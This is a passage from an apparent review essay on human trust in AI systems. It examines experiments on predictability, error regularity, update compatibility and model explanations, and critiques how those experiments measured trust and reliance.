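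Lee and See's theory predicts this result, because an agent that misses most of its targets does not achieve the player's goals, however regularly it misses. But the experiment's design could also explain it. Daronnat and colleagues concede that they made the unreliable agents so inaccurate that players struggled to see how the agents' errors differed. Average trust was also close to 1, the lowest possible rating, which left little room for a difference to appear. So the experiment does not establish that regularity only matters for competent systems.

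Reliability had a much larger effect on trust than regularity. Across the four imperfect agents, average trust was about 4.9 points higher for reliable agents than for unreliable ones, and about 0.8 points higher when errors were regular rather than random. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's regression, which gives predictability a larger test statistic than reliability (139.3 against 28.4).

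### Better results as a reason for trust

Players also destroyed more missiles with the regular agent (82%) than with the random one (72%). They may have trusted the regular agent more because they were doing well with it, rather than because they could predict it.

Before the experiment, Daronnat and colleagues ran the agents without players and found no significant difference in performance between agents of the same reliability. This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, but if they were, and both would hit 70% of the missiles alone, then players added 12 percentage points to the regular agent's hit rate and only 2 to the random agent's. A player who notices that the crosshair is always too far to the upper right can move it down and to the left each time, but when the error is random, she has to look at each shot to see what is wrong with it.

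The measure of reliance has a similar problem. A player who already knows which way to move the crosshair makes each correction faster, so she may spend fewer seconds in control without leaving more decisions to the agent.

Over all rounds, players' trust was more closely related to the time they spent in control (a correlation of −0.80) and to workload (−0.73) than to the share of missiles destroyed (0.61). These correlations combine reliable and unreliable agents, so they mostly reflect the large difference between the two. They don't establish whether success was the main reason for trust, or why players preferred Alpha to Gamma. Daronnat and colleagues also didn't ask players where an agent would aim next, or how predictable they found it. Players probably learned the direction of the regular agent's errors, since their results improved so much, but the experiment didn't measure this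 directly.

Karki and Albutihe (2024), in *Assessing The affect of Predictability on Interaction With AI in VR*, created predictable and unpredictable versions of an AI that helped people move objects in virtual reality. A preliminary study confirmed that people perceived the versions differently. In the main experiment, participants finished faster with the predictable AI and described it as "smooth", while they found the other one frustrating and confusing. Satisfaction, sense of control, workload and errors did not differ significantly between the versions, but with a planned sample of only 21 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment did not measure trust, though it suggests that people can notice that a system is more predictable, and work faster with it, without rating the experience much higher.

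### Errors that people can learn to avoid

Some AI errors can't be corrected with a small adjustment. A doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis has to reject it and work out the answer herself, so she needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), using an online game in which workers inspected products on a factory line. Workers could accept an AI's judgement about whether each product was defective or work it out without the AI. They lost more by accepting a wrong judgement than they earned by accepting a correct one.

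The researchers varied how simple the AI's error boundary was and how strictly its errors followed that boundary. An AI that fails on red products has a simple boundary, and one that fails on products that are small and either red or square has a more complicated one. If the errors follow the red-product boundary strictly, the AI is always wrong on red products and always right on the rest, but if they follow it loosely, the AI is only wrong more often on red products.

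A made-up scoring system shows why this matters when accuracy stays the same. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A worker gains 1 point for accepting a correct judgement, loses 4 for accepting a wrong one and scores nothing for doing the work herself. If she always accepts, her average score per product is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0

If she knows exactly which products the AI gets wrong, she accepts only the correct judgements and scores 0.8 per product. But if the errors are completely random, experience won't help her, and her expected score can't exceed zero.

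Workers did better when the boundaries were simpler and the errors followed them more strictly. The experiment shows that regular errors can improve people's decisions about when to rely on an AI, even if the AI is no more accurate. This is evidence about appropriate reliance, which is different from trust as an attitude. A worker who has learned to reject every judgement about red products may have a lower opinion of the AI than a colleague who hasn't noticed the pattern.

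### Updates that raise accuracy and break habits

What a person has learned about a system's errors can become wrong when its developers improve it. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues defined the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

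A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The score doesn't measure how many old errors the update fixes, so a model can become more accurate and still have low compatibility.

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 cases right, and its user has learned exactly which 80. An update raises this to 85. If the new model still gets the original 80 right and adds 5 more, its compatibility is 80/80, or 1. The user can carry on as before without making any new mistakes. But suppose it gets only 68 of the original 80 right, along with 17 of the 20 that the old model got wrong. Then its compatibility is 68/80, or 0.85. A user who still relies on it for the original 80 cases will accept 12 wrong answers, and will do 17 of the other cases herself for no reason. Under the scoring system above, her total falls from 80 points to

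68 × 1 − 12 × 4 = 20

although the model is more accurate than before.

Bansal and colleagues found that updates of this kind can make people and AI perform worse together. They also tested standard training methods on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and the resulting updates were not compatible. They proposed adding a penalty during training for errors that the previous model did not make. Developers can adjust the size of the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

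These experiments separate accuracy from familiarity better than most, because the updates make the model more accurate but less familiar. However, they measure performance, not trust. After an incompatible update, people may keep trusting a model too much until they discover the new errors, and then trust it less than its accuracy warrants. Reports from people who were using a product when it changed are better evidence of how updates affect trust.

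### Robots with hidden reasons and aids that imitate their users

A system can also seem irregular because people can't see what it is responding to. In *I See What You Did There*, Bob Schadenberg and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a robot's behaviour. Some viewers could see what caused it, while others could not, because there was no cause or because it was hidden from view. Viewers who could not see a cause rated the robot as less predictable and less competent than the others did. The ratings of unpredictability statistically explained part of the difference in competence ratings.

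Viewers thought the robot whose reasons were hidden was less competent than the one whose reasons were visible, although both behaved equally sensibly. Its apparent unpredictability seems to have lowered their opinion of its ability. In the dairy experiments, trust depended mainly on perceived competence. If people use predictability to judge competence, the two may not be competing explanations of trust. But the viewers only watched videos, and thinking a robot competent is not the same as trusting it.

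Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied advice that people could anticipate because it matched what they would have done. They call this match strategic conformance. Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, such as turning one or turning the other, and each controller has their own habits. The researchers recorded how controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later, they gave the controllers what was presented as a computer's advice on the same kind of conflict. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted advice in their own style more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

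Both kinds of advice would have solved the problem, so correctness can't explain this result, but preference might. A controller who always turns the aircraft behind may think this is the better solution, and would then accept the advice because she agrees with it, rather than because she can predict it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing advice that she can predict but dislikes, for example from a computer that she knows always turns the aircraft in front.

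### Separating accuracy, regularity and ease of correction

When experimenters change a system's behaviour and keep the people and the task the same, they can show that the change affected trust, but not necessarily why. In the missile game, the regular agent was easier to predict and correct, and players were more successful with it. Any of these differences could have raised trust.

Better matching of the agents would not solve this. Suppose, to keep the geometry simple, that an agent can only miss to the left or the right. Its typical miss, measured as the square root of the average squared error, depends on its constant offset and its random spread:

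typical miss = √(offset² + spread²)

If one agent has an offset and another has none, and players can use what they learn, an experimenter can match the agents' accuracy before players correct for the offset or after, but not both. For example, an agent with an offset of 8 millimetres and a spread of 6 has a typical miss of 10, the same as an agent with no offset and a spread of 10. The two are equally accurate when they play alone. But once a player has learned the first agent's offset, she can correct for it, and that agent's typical miss falls to 6. The second agent's stays at 10 because it has no offset to correct. The experimenter could raise the first agent's spread to 10 so that both had the same typical miss after correction, but the first agent would then be less accurate on its own.

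Outside a game, irregular behaviour is often also a sign of inaccuracy. If a chatbot gives contradictory answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong, so a user who notices the inconsistency also knows that the chatbot has made an error.

Successful results may not fully explain trust, since Muir and Moray's operators lost trust after signs of incompetence that did not affect the plant's overall performance. But this finding supports perceived competence as an explanation at least as much as predictability. To isolate predictability in the missile game, experimenters could have players watch the agents without touching the crosshair, ask them where each agent will aim next, and then ask how much they trust it. Players could learn the regular agent's offset but not use it to raise their score, so a difference in trust between equally accurate agents would be much harder to attribute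 to success.

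## Experiments that make an unchanged model easier to predict

Making a system more regular in an experiment usually makes it more useful too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only how they presented their apartment-price model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data.

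### One model shown in four ways

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight. It was also either open, with its coefficients shown, or closed, with them hidden. This made four groups, and a fifth group estimated prices without a model.

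Participants could work out the open two-feature model's output by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The screen showed $1,000,000, because the experimenters rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added six more coefficients. For the main comparisons, the experimenters picked apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price.

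In the training phase, participants saw the model's prediction for each of ten apartments, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual sale price. In the testing phase, they saw twelve new apartments and did three things for each:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction and rated how confident they were that it was right.
3. They gave their own estimate of the sale price.

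Participants did not learn the sale prices in this phase. The first ten apartments were ordinary, and the last two had odd layouts that led the model to predict prices that were far too high.

### Better predictions without more reliance

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people with the open two-feature model predicted its outputs much better than the other groups did (t(994) = −12.06). Trust was measured by how close people's own estimates ended up to the model's, and on this measure they did not differ significantly from people with the closed eight-feature model (p = 0.5). The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere, and produced the same two results.

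People's stated confidence in the model rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). In the second experiment, the difference was smaller (d = 0.07) and not significant. These results are compatible, because the second experiment had only about 150 people per group and could easily have missed an effect of 0.23. The average effect, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17. Making the model easier to predict may therefore have slightly improved people's attitude toward it without changing what they did.

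A weakness of the planned comparison is that the open two-feature model differs from the closed eight-feature model in two ways, since it shows its coefficients and has fewer of them. If one difference increases reliance and the other reduces it, they can cancel out. An analysis of all four groups, in the paper's appendix, suggests that this happened in the first experiment. People followed open models slightly less closely than closed ones (p = 0.016), and the size of this effect did not noticeably depend on the number of features. So displaying the two-feature model's coefficients seems to have made it easier to predict and slightly reduced people's reliance on it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the effect of openness was not a preregistered hypothesis and was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.07).

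The third experiment measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. A thousand new participants estimated all the prices before hearing about any model, then revised their estimates with a model's help. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the closed eight-feature model (p = 0.205). The analysis of all four groups again found an effect of openness alone (p = 0.001), but that kind of test does not show whether openness raised or lowered the weight. Another group, who saw the closed model's predictions labeled "Human Expert", relied on them about as much as people who knew they came from a model.

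### When showing more makes a model harder to predict

The open eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to predict. In the first experiment, people who could see its eight coefficients guessed its outputs less accurately than people who saw no coefficients (p = 0.002). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison and warn that the result could be due to chance, but the open eight-feature model was also the hardest to predict in the second experiment.

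People in this group had all the information that made the two-feature model easy to predict. The coefficients for bathrooms and floor area were the same in both models, and the other six features did not change the rounded price of the ten ordinary apartments. Anyone who ignored those six would have predicted the eight-feature model as well as the two-feature one. But participants could not have known this, and the extra numbers seem to have distracted them. People with the closed model may have done better because they had to learn typical prices from the training examples instead of attempting a long calculation.

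If an experiment shows people the internals of a complicated model and their trust doesn't increase, the reason may be that they became no better at predicting its outputs.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

The experimenters invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet to see whether people could tell when the model was wrong. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000, but would have priced it at $816,000 with one bathroom. The other two bathrooms, which a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs, added $700,000.

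All four groups with a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than people without one, but people with open models stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with closed models (p = 0.003). An invented apartment has no sale price, so calling the prediction a mistake relies on common sense. The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, although the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Here, people with open and closed models did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the prediction.

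Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the three-bathroom result. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen or written down pulls their next estimate towards it. People with the open two-feature model correctly guessed that it would predict a very high price, and this guess may then have served as an anchor that made them worse at correcting the model. People with closed models wrongly assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed too low a prediction, and this lower anchor may have helped them correct it.

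The other explanation is information overload. People who were busy with the coefficients may not have noticed that the apartment was odd.

In the third experiment, participants could see their own earlier estimate instead of a guess about the model, and openness no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the model, which fits the anchoring explanation. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the open model again stayed closer to its inflated prices (p < 0.001). With the message, participants corrected the model more overall, and the difference between open and closed was no longer significant.

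The difference appeared even when nobody had guessed the model's output, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the results support information overload. But the open model in this experiment displayed only two coefficients and a fixed adjustment, which is little information to take in. People may instead have accepted the price because they could see a calculation that justified it. The red message would have weakened that effect too, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

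The coefficients did help the researchers, who noticed how much the model added for each bathroom and designed the odd apartments to expose that mistake. Someone looking for cases where a formula fails can use its coefficients to find them, but participants who were pricing one apartment after another mostly did not use them this way.

### Explanations compared with feedback on results

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of explaining a model and of telling people whether its predictions came true. In two preregistered experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5.

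Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's output in general, or a chart of those that influenced its output for the couple in question. Some people in each group also learned what had happened with each couple before moving on to the next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the effects on weight of advice, in standard deviations.

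| What participants received | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| General explanation | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Explanation for each couple | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that feedback reliably increased trust but explanations did not. The only significant effect of an explanation depended on which cases they excluded because the participant and the AI already nearly agreed. But all four point estimates for explanations are positive, at about 0.09 to 0.15, which is between a third and a half of the effect of feedback. This looks more like weak evidence for a small effect than evidence for no effect.

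The experiments also didn't test whether the charts made the AI more predictable, because participants didn't have to guess its estimates. A chart can show that a factor matters a lot without letting people work out the AI's estimate for the next couple.

With feedback on outcomes, the share of answers that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues calculated weight of advice without taking absolute values, so it exceeds 1 if a person goes past the AI's estimate and is negative if they move away from it. For example, a person who starts at 40%, sees the AI estimate 60% and changes their answer to 80% has a weight of 2. Part of the increase in the average weight therefore came from people who went further than the AI rather than adopting its estimate. They may have learned that every couple's outcome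 was a yes or a no, and that a bold answer could do better than a cautious one.

Trust also depended on recent experience. After people with feedback followed advice that made an estimate worse, they gave the AI less weight on the next couple of estimates. Feedback increased reliance more, and more consistently, than it improved accuracy, which rose significantly in only one of the two experiments.

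### Learning how a recommendation is calculated

Explanations may even reduce reliance if they make people think they can do the AI's job themselves. In a 2024 laboratory experiment, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread shop (*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). Each day, participants decided how many loaves to order without knowing how many customers would come. For 30 rounds, they entered their own order, saw an AI's recommendation and chose between the two. Their bonus depended on their profit.

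The analysis included 609 people, 516 of whom had the AI's help. These 516 received different information about the AI and rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 at the end.

| Information about the AI | Rounds in which people followed it | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it works as it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates each order | 39.9% | 3.93 |
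| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total profit beside the participant's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who received both explanations followed the AI less often than people with only general information (p = 0.015), although they didn't report less trust. Those who learned only how the AI calculates orders also followed it less, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). Participants would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the AI's recommendations, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than the AI.

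Altintas and colleagues call their explanation "computational overconfidence". They suggest that once people could see how the AI arrived at an order, they felt able to simulate it and wrongly concluded that they could beat it. If so, being better able to predict an AI could reduce people's reliance on it. But this explanation is based on participants' comments at the end of the experiment. The experiment did not test whether participants could predict the AI's recommendations or measure how confident they were in their own orders. Participants may instead have thought the AI's method was too crude.

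A field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues, which Altintas and colleagues describe, provides some support. A retail company was replacing a simple system for reordering stock, based on a weighted moving average, with a neural network that its managers could not interpret. The managers used the neural network's advice more than the simpler system's. Interviews revealed that they had used their knowledge of the simpler system to confirm opinions they already held. Unlike the apartment experiments, this one compared two different models.

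The bread experiment also varied how uncertain demand was. When demand could be anywhere between 50 and 950 loaves, people followed the AI in 48.3% of rounds, compared with 37.5% when demand stayed between 450 and 550. Yet their trust at the end was lower, at 3.82 compared with 4.82. They may have relied on the AI because they had little confidence in their own guesses, even though its recommendations often looked wrong by the end of the day.

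Trust was highest among people who saw the AI's profits beside their own, at both levels of uncertainty. But the researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so it may have differed from them in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where information about the AI's results also raised trust more than information about how it worked.

Explanations slightly increased reliance on the AI in the speed-dating experiments, had no effect in the planned comparisons for apartments, and reduced reliance in the bread experiments. The results may differ because step-by-step instructions for calculating an order give people a method they could use in place of the AI, while a chart of important factors does not. None of the experiments tested this possibility.

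### Whether prediction really has no effect on trust

The apartment experiments, the only ones of the three that measured prediction, suggest that being able to predict a model does not have a large effect on how much people rely on it. With about 250 people per group, the first experiment would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. But the experiments don't show that prediction has no effect on trust, because a smaller effect is still possible and several features of the experiments may have hidden one.

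Participants in the first two experiments had other evidence about how far to trust the model. Before the testing phase, they all saw its predictions for ten apartments beside the actual sale prices, and the two-feature model was off by about $172,000 on average. Being able to predict the model's next output may add little to that evidence. The third experiment partly answers this objection, because its participants never saw how accurate the model was, and the planned comparison still found no significant difference. However, they were not asked to predict the model's outputs, so the evidence that the open two-feature model was easier to predict comes from the earlier experiments.

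The apartment experiments also had low stakes. Participants received a fixed payment ($2.50 in the first two experiments) and lost nothing by following a bad prediction. If trust requires risk, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, the participants' answers may not have reflected trust at all. But low stakes are unlikely to be the only reason for the weak results. The speed-dating and bread experiments paid people according to how well they did, and explanations had no large positive effect there either.

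Most participants probably also knew too little about Manhattan property to gain what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. A local estate agent might decide that the formula's $350,000 per bathroom is reasonable for large apartments and absurd for small ones, but a person from another state couldn't judge it.

Displaying the coefficients changed how well people could predict the model, but it may also have lowered their opinion of its quality. The two-feature model ignored six facts that people could see about each apartment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have thought it too simple. The eight-feature model subtracted money for each additional room, to compensate for overlap with the bedroom and bathroom counts, and people may have taken this for a mistake.

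These two effects could cancel out in a comparison between groups. Suppose that people who predict the model well give its advice a weight of 0.55, and people who predict it badly give it 0.45. Displaying the formula raises the share of good predictors from 30% to 80%, but it also makes the model look crude, which lowers everyone's weight by 0.05. The averages are then

closed model: 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.48

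open model: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48

The groups rely on the model equally, but within each group, the people who predict the model better rely on it more. Researchers could look for this pattern by using participants' guesses about the model to compare individuals within each group. They would still have to rule out that some people are more attentive, and therefore both predict the model better and give more weight to its advice.

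## Explanation experiments that measure both prediction and trust

Several other studies of explanations, unlike the speed-dating and bread experiments, measured both how well participants could predict a system and how much those same participants trusted it. If explanations build trust by making a system predictable, both measures should rise together. Sometimes they did, but more often only one changed.

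### A game-playing agent and a self-driving car

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies. The 120 participants, divided evenly into four groups, watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group saw only the clips, while the other three could also ask why the agent had taken an action or why it had not taken a different one.

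Two of these groups received causal explanations, which linked an action to the agent's goal. For example, the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because it needed more supply depots, which would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings. The remaining group learned only which variable an action was likely to increase.

Participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction, so always answering "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

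| What participants received | Average prediction score |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
| The variable an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Simpler causal explanations | 10.90 |

People with the simpler causal explanations predicted the agent significantly better than people with none (p = 0.006). But they did not rate it significantly higher on any of the four trust items (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). The paper's abstract suggests that causal explanations also improved trust, but its results do not support this.

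One of the items was about predictability, and people who predicted the agent better did not rate it as significantly more predictable or rate the explanations significantly higher for understanding. They may not have noticed how much they had learned. If trust depends on perceived predictability, we would not expect their trust to have risen much.

Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second explanation fits Lee and See's theory that people trust systems that achieve their goals. The experiment also had just 30 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences in trust of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. That is three times the rise in stated confidence in the first apartment experiment.

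*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) compared different ways of presenting the same rules in a larger experiment, with 231 participants. Participants watched four short videos of a simulated self-driving car on a highway and predicted its next actions. They then repeated the task with an explanation of how the car decides what to do, presented as a decision tree, a text description, a simplified text description or a short computer program.

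Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction, from 0.2 to 1. The main score combined accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ(c_after × δ_after) − Σ(c_before × δ_before)

Here, c is the confidence rating and δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A person who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.8 afterwards gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 on that question. A person can also raise their score by becoming more confident in answers that were already right, so Tambwekar and Gombolay also counted correct answers separately.

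People with the decision tree did best. Regression estimates suggest they got 1.1 to 1.3 more answers right out of four than people with either text version, although the simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. Participants still rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Trust did not differ significantly between the four formats.

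Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether having one affects trust. Its trust measure may also have been insensitive. Before the prediction tasks, some participants watched a video of the car reaching the finish line, and others watched a video of it crashing. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the agent but did not report significantly less trust in it. Since even a crash made no significant difference to reported trust, an effect of better prediction could easily have gone undetected.

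Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that people watching a simulation may not have appreciated the consequences of relying on a real car. The survey also used the phrase "this explainable agent", which some participants may have taken to mean the explanation.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Trust and prediction rose together in part of an experiment in *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a robot to open medicine bottles, some with a safety lock that it had to push and twist. The experiment had 150 participants, according to the researchers' account in Smithsonian Magazine.

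One group watched videos of the robot without an explanation. Three other groups also saw a panel that displayed its actions step by step as symbols, a haptic panel that used colours to show the forces on its gripper, or both. A fifth group received a written summary after the robot had finished.

After watching two demonstrations, participants rated their trust in the robot. They then watched the robot again without explanations and, after each part of the video, predicted its action from a list of eight. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

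| Explanation | Average trust | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbols | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbols and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The two groups that saw the symbols trusted the robot most and predicted its behavior best. People who had the written summary also predicted the robot better than people without an explanation, by about 11 percentage points, but trusted it slightly less.

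If each group had about 30 people, the summary's advantage in prediction is a little over twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The difference in trust is much less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 12 points to an increase of about 8.

*A tale of two explanations* concludes that live displays of the robot's decisions promoted trust better than summaries did. The displays may have made the robot seem more competent, because viewers could match each movement to a step in a plan. They may also have made the robot seem more predictable. Participants rated their trust before the prediction test, so success in the test cannot have caused the higher ratings, but participants may already have had a sense of how well they could predict the robot.

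### Trust without better prediction

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that people who predicted a system about equally well trusted it to different degrees. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that estimated whether someone had drunk too much to drive, based on the person's weight, sex, stomach fullness, how many units of alcohol they had drunk and over how long.

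During training, participants judged a series of cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Another received counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units. A control group saw only a description of the outcome. All three groups then judged new cases without feedback or explanations.

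People given counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than people given causal explanations. They were more satisfied than the causal group and reported more trust. Warren and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to improve prediction more than causal explanations did, because counterfactuals prompt people to consider several possibilities.

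This suggests that an explanation can increase trust without making a system more predictable, perhaps because people enjoy the explanation more or find it more complete. But the paper's abstract describes the ratings as trust in the explanations, and people may trust an explanation more than they trust the system. The prediction test is also limited because the app's output counted as the correct answer, so participants could do well by learning about alcohol limits without thinking about the app.

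Warren and colleagues worry that satisfying explanations could make people more confident in a system without teaching them anything about it. This seems to have happened in an earlier study they describe, which used a simulated app that advised people on insulin doses. People who received rules contrasting one dose with another said they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

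### Feeling informed and predicting well

People's opinions of an explanation are often closely related to their trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent. Each person received one of seven types of explanation or none. At the end, they completed a trust questionnaire and a 30-item survey about how explainable the agent was, including whether they could repeat the steps it took to reach its conclusions.

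People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (ρ = 0.56), which Silva and colleagues write confirms the intuition that an explainable agent is "inherently more trustworthy". But no type of explanation raised trust significantly. People given counterfactual explanations rated the agent significantly more explainable than people given none did (177 versus 158 on average), while the two groups' trust scores were nearly the same (64.7 and 63.1).

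The difference in explainability was about 0.7 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.56 came from explainability causing trust, trust should have risen by roughly 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.39 standard deviations, or 4 to 5 points, but it rose by 1.6. With about 36 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 5 points either way, so the results are compatible with both no effect and the full effect. The correlation could also have arisen because some people give generous ratings to everything.

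Participants in this experiment did not have to predict the agent. Learning to do so would have been hard, because the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question. The survey therefore measured, at most, perceived predictability. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the agent's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

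*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also found that explanations had no effect on trust, in an experiment on university admissions. The 199 participants used interfaces that differed in whether they revealed the algorithm's internal workings and whether they were interactive. All the participants learned about a single algorithm, whereas the agents changed in the virtual agent experiment, so that change may not be the only reason explanations had no effect there.

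Hase and Bansal, who found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions, did not measure trust. But their 2,166 responses, from 39 tests, allow a comparison of five types of explanation:

- **LIME** lists the features that most influenced an output, with weights.
- **Anchor** gives conditions under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- **Prototype** shows a similar example that the model has learned from.
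- **Decision boundary** shows changes to the input that would reverse the output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table compares each type's average rating (from 1 to 7) with its change in prediction accuracy (in percentage points). The changes combine forward and counterfactual tests.

| Explanation | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income |
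|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

For the income model, participants rated LIME and the composite explanations highest. LIME improved their predictions by about 11 points, while the composite made almost no difference. This could mean people liked having more information even when they could not use it. But most of the estimates have margins of error of around 9 or 10 points, so the difference between LIME and the composite could be due to chance.

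Prediction scores can miss some of what people learn. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people guess whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then edit each review to make the model less confident in its classification. One model was simple and assigned a weight to each word. In the test, people who had seen these weights during their training guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. But their edits reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the other group.

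They had apparently learned that certain words mattered but couldn't add up the effects of all the words in a review. Similarly, an explanation might teach people enough about how a system behaves to raise or lower their trust in it, without improving their scores on a simulation test.

### Predicting an AI is different from deciding with it

Even a good simulation test may not show how people will respond to a system when they use it. People who have to predict an AI must pay attention to its explanations, but people using it to make a decision can skim or ignore them.

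In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with an AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and the AI judged 18 of them correctly. For half of the meals, the AI explained its judgment with four photographs of similar meals. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

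In the first experiment, 183 participants (after exclusions) predicted what the AI would decide. They also saw the true fat content of each meal, so a person who always expected the AI to be right would have scored 75%. In the second experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the fat content.

People who predicted the AI's outputs trusted and preferred the version that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. A researcher who ran only the prediction experiment would have recommended the explanation that people trusted less when making their own decisions.

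The second group also noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw similar meals. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could discover by comparing the photographs. The group still trusted the version with ingredients more, so more trust did not come with more appropriate reliance.

The task may not fully explain the reversal, because the experiments had different participants and the explanations in the second one also indicated the AI's recommendation. But the reversal still raises a doubt about the other experiments. Participants studied the StarCraft agent, the car and the alcohol app in order to predict them, so their trust ratings may not match those of people who only want a system's help.

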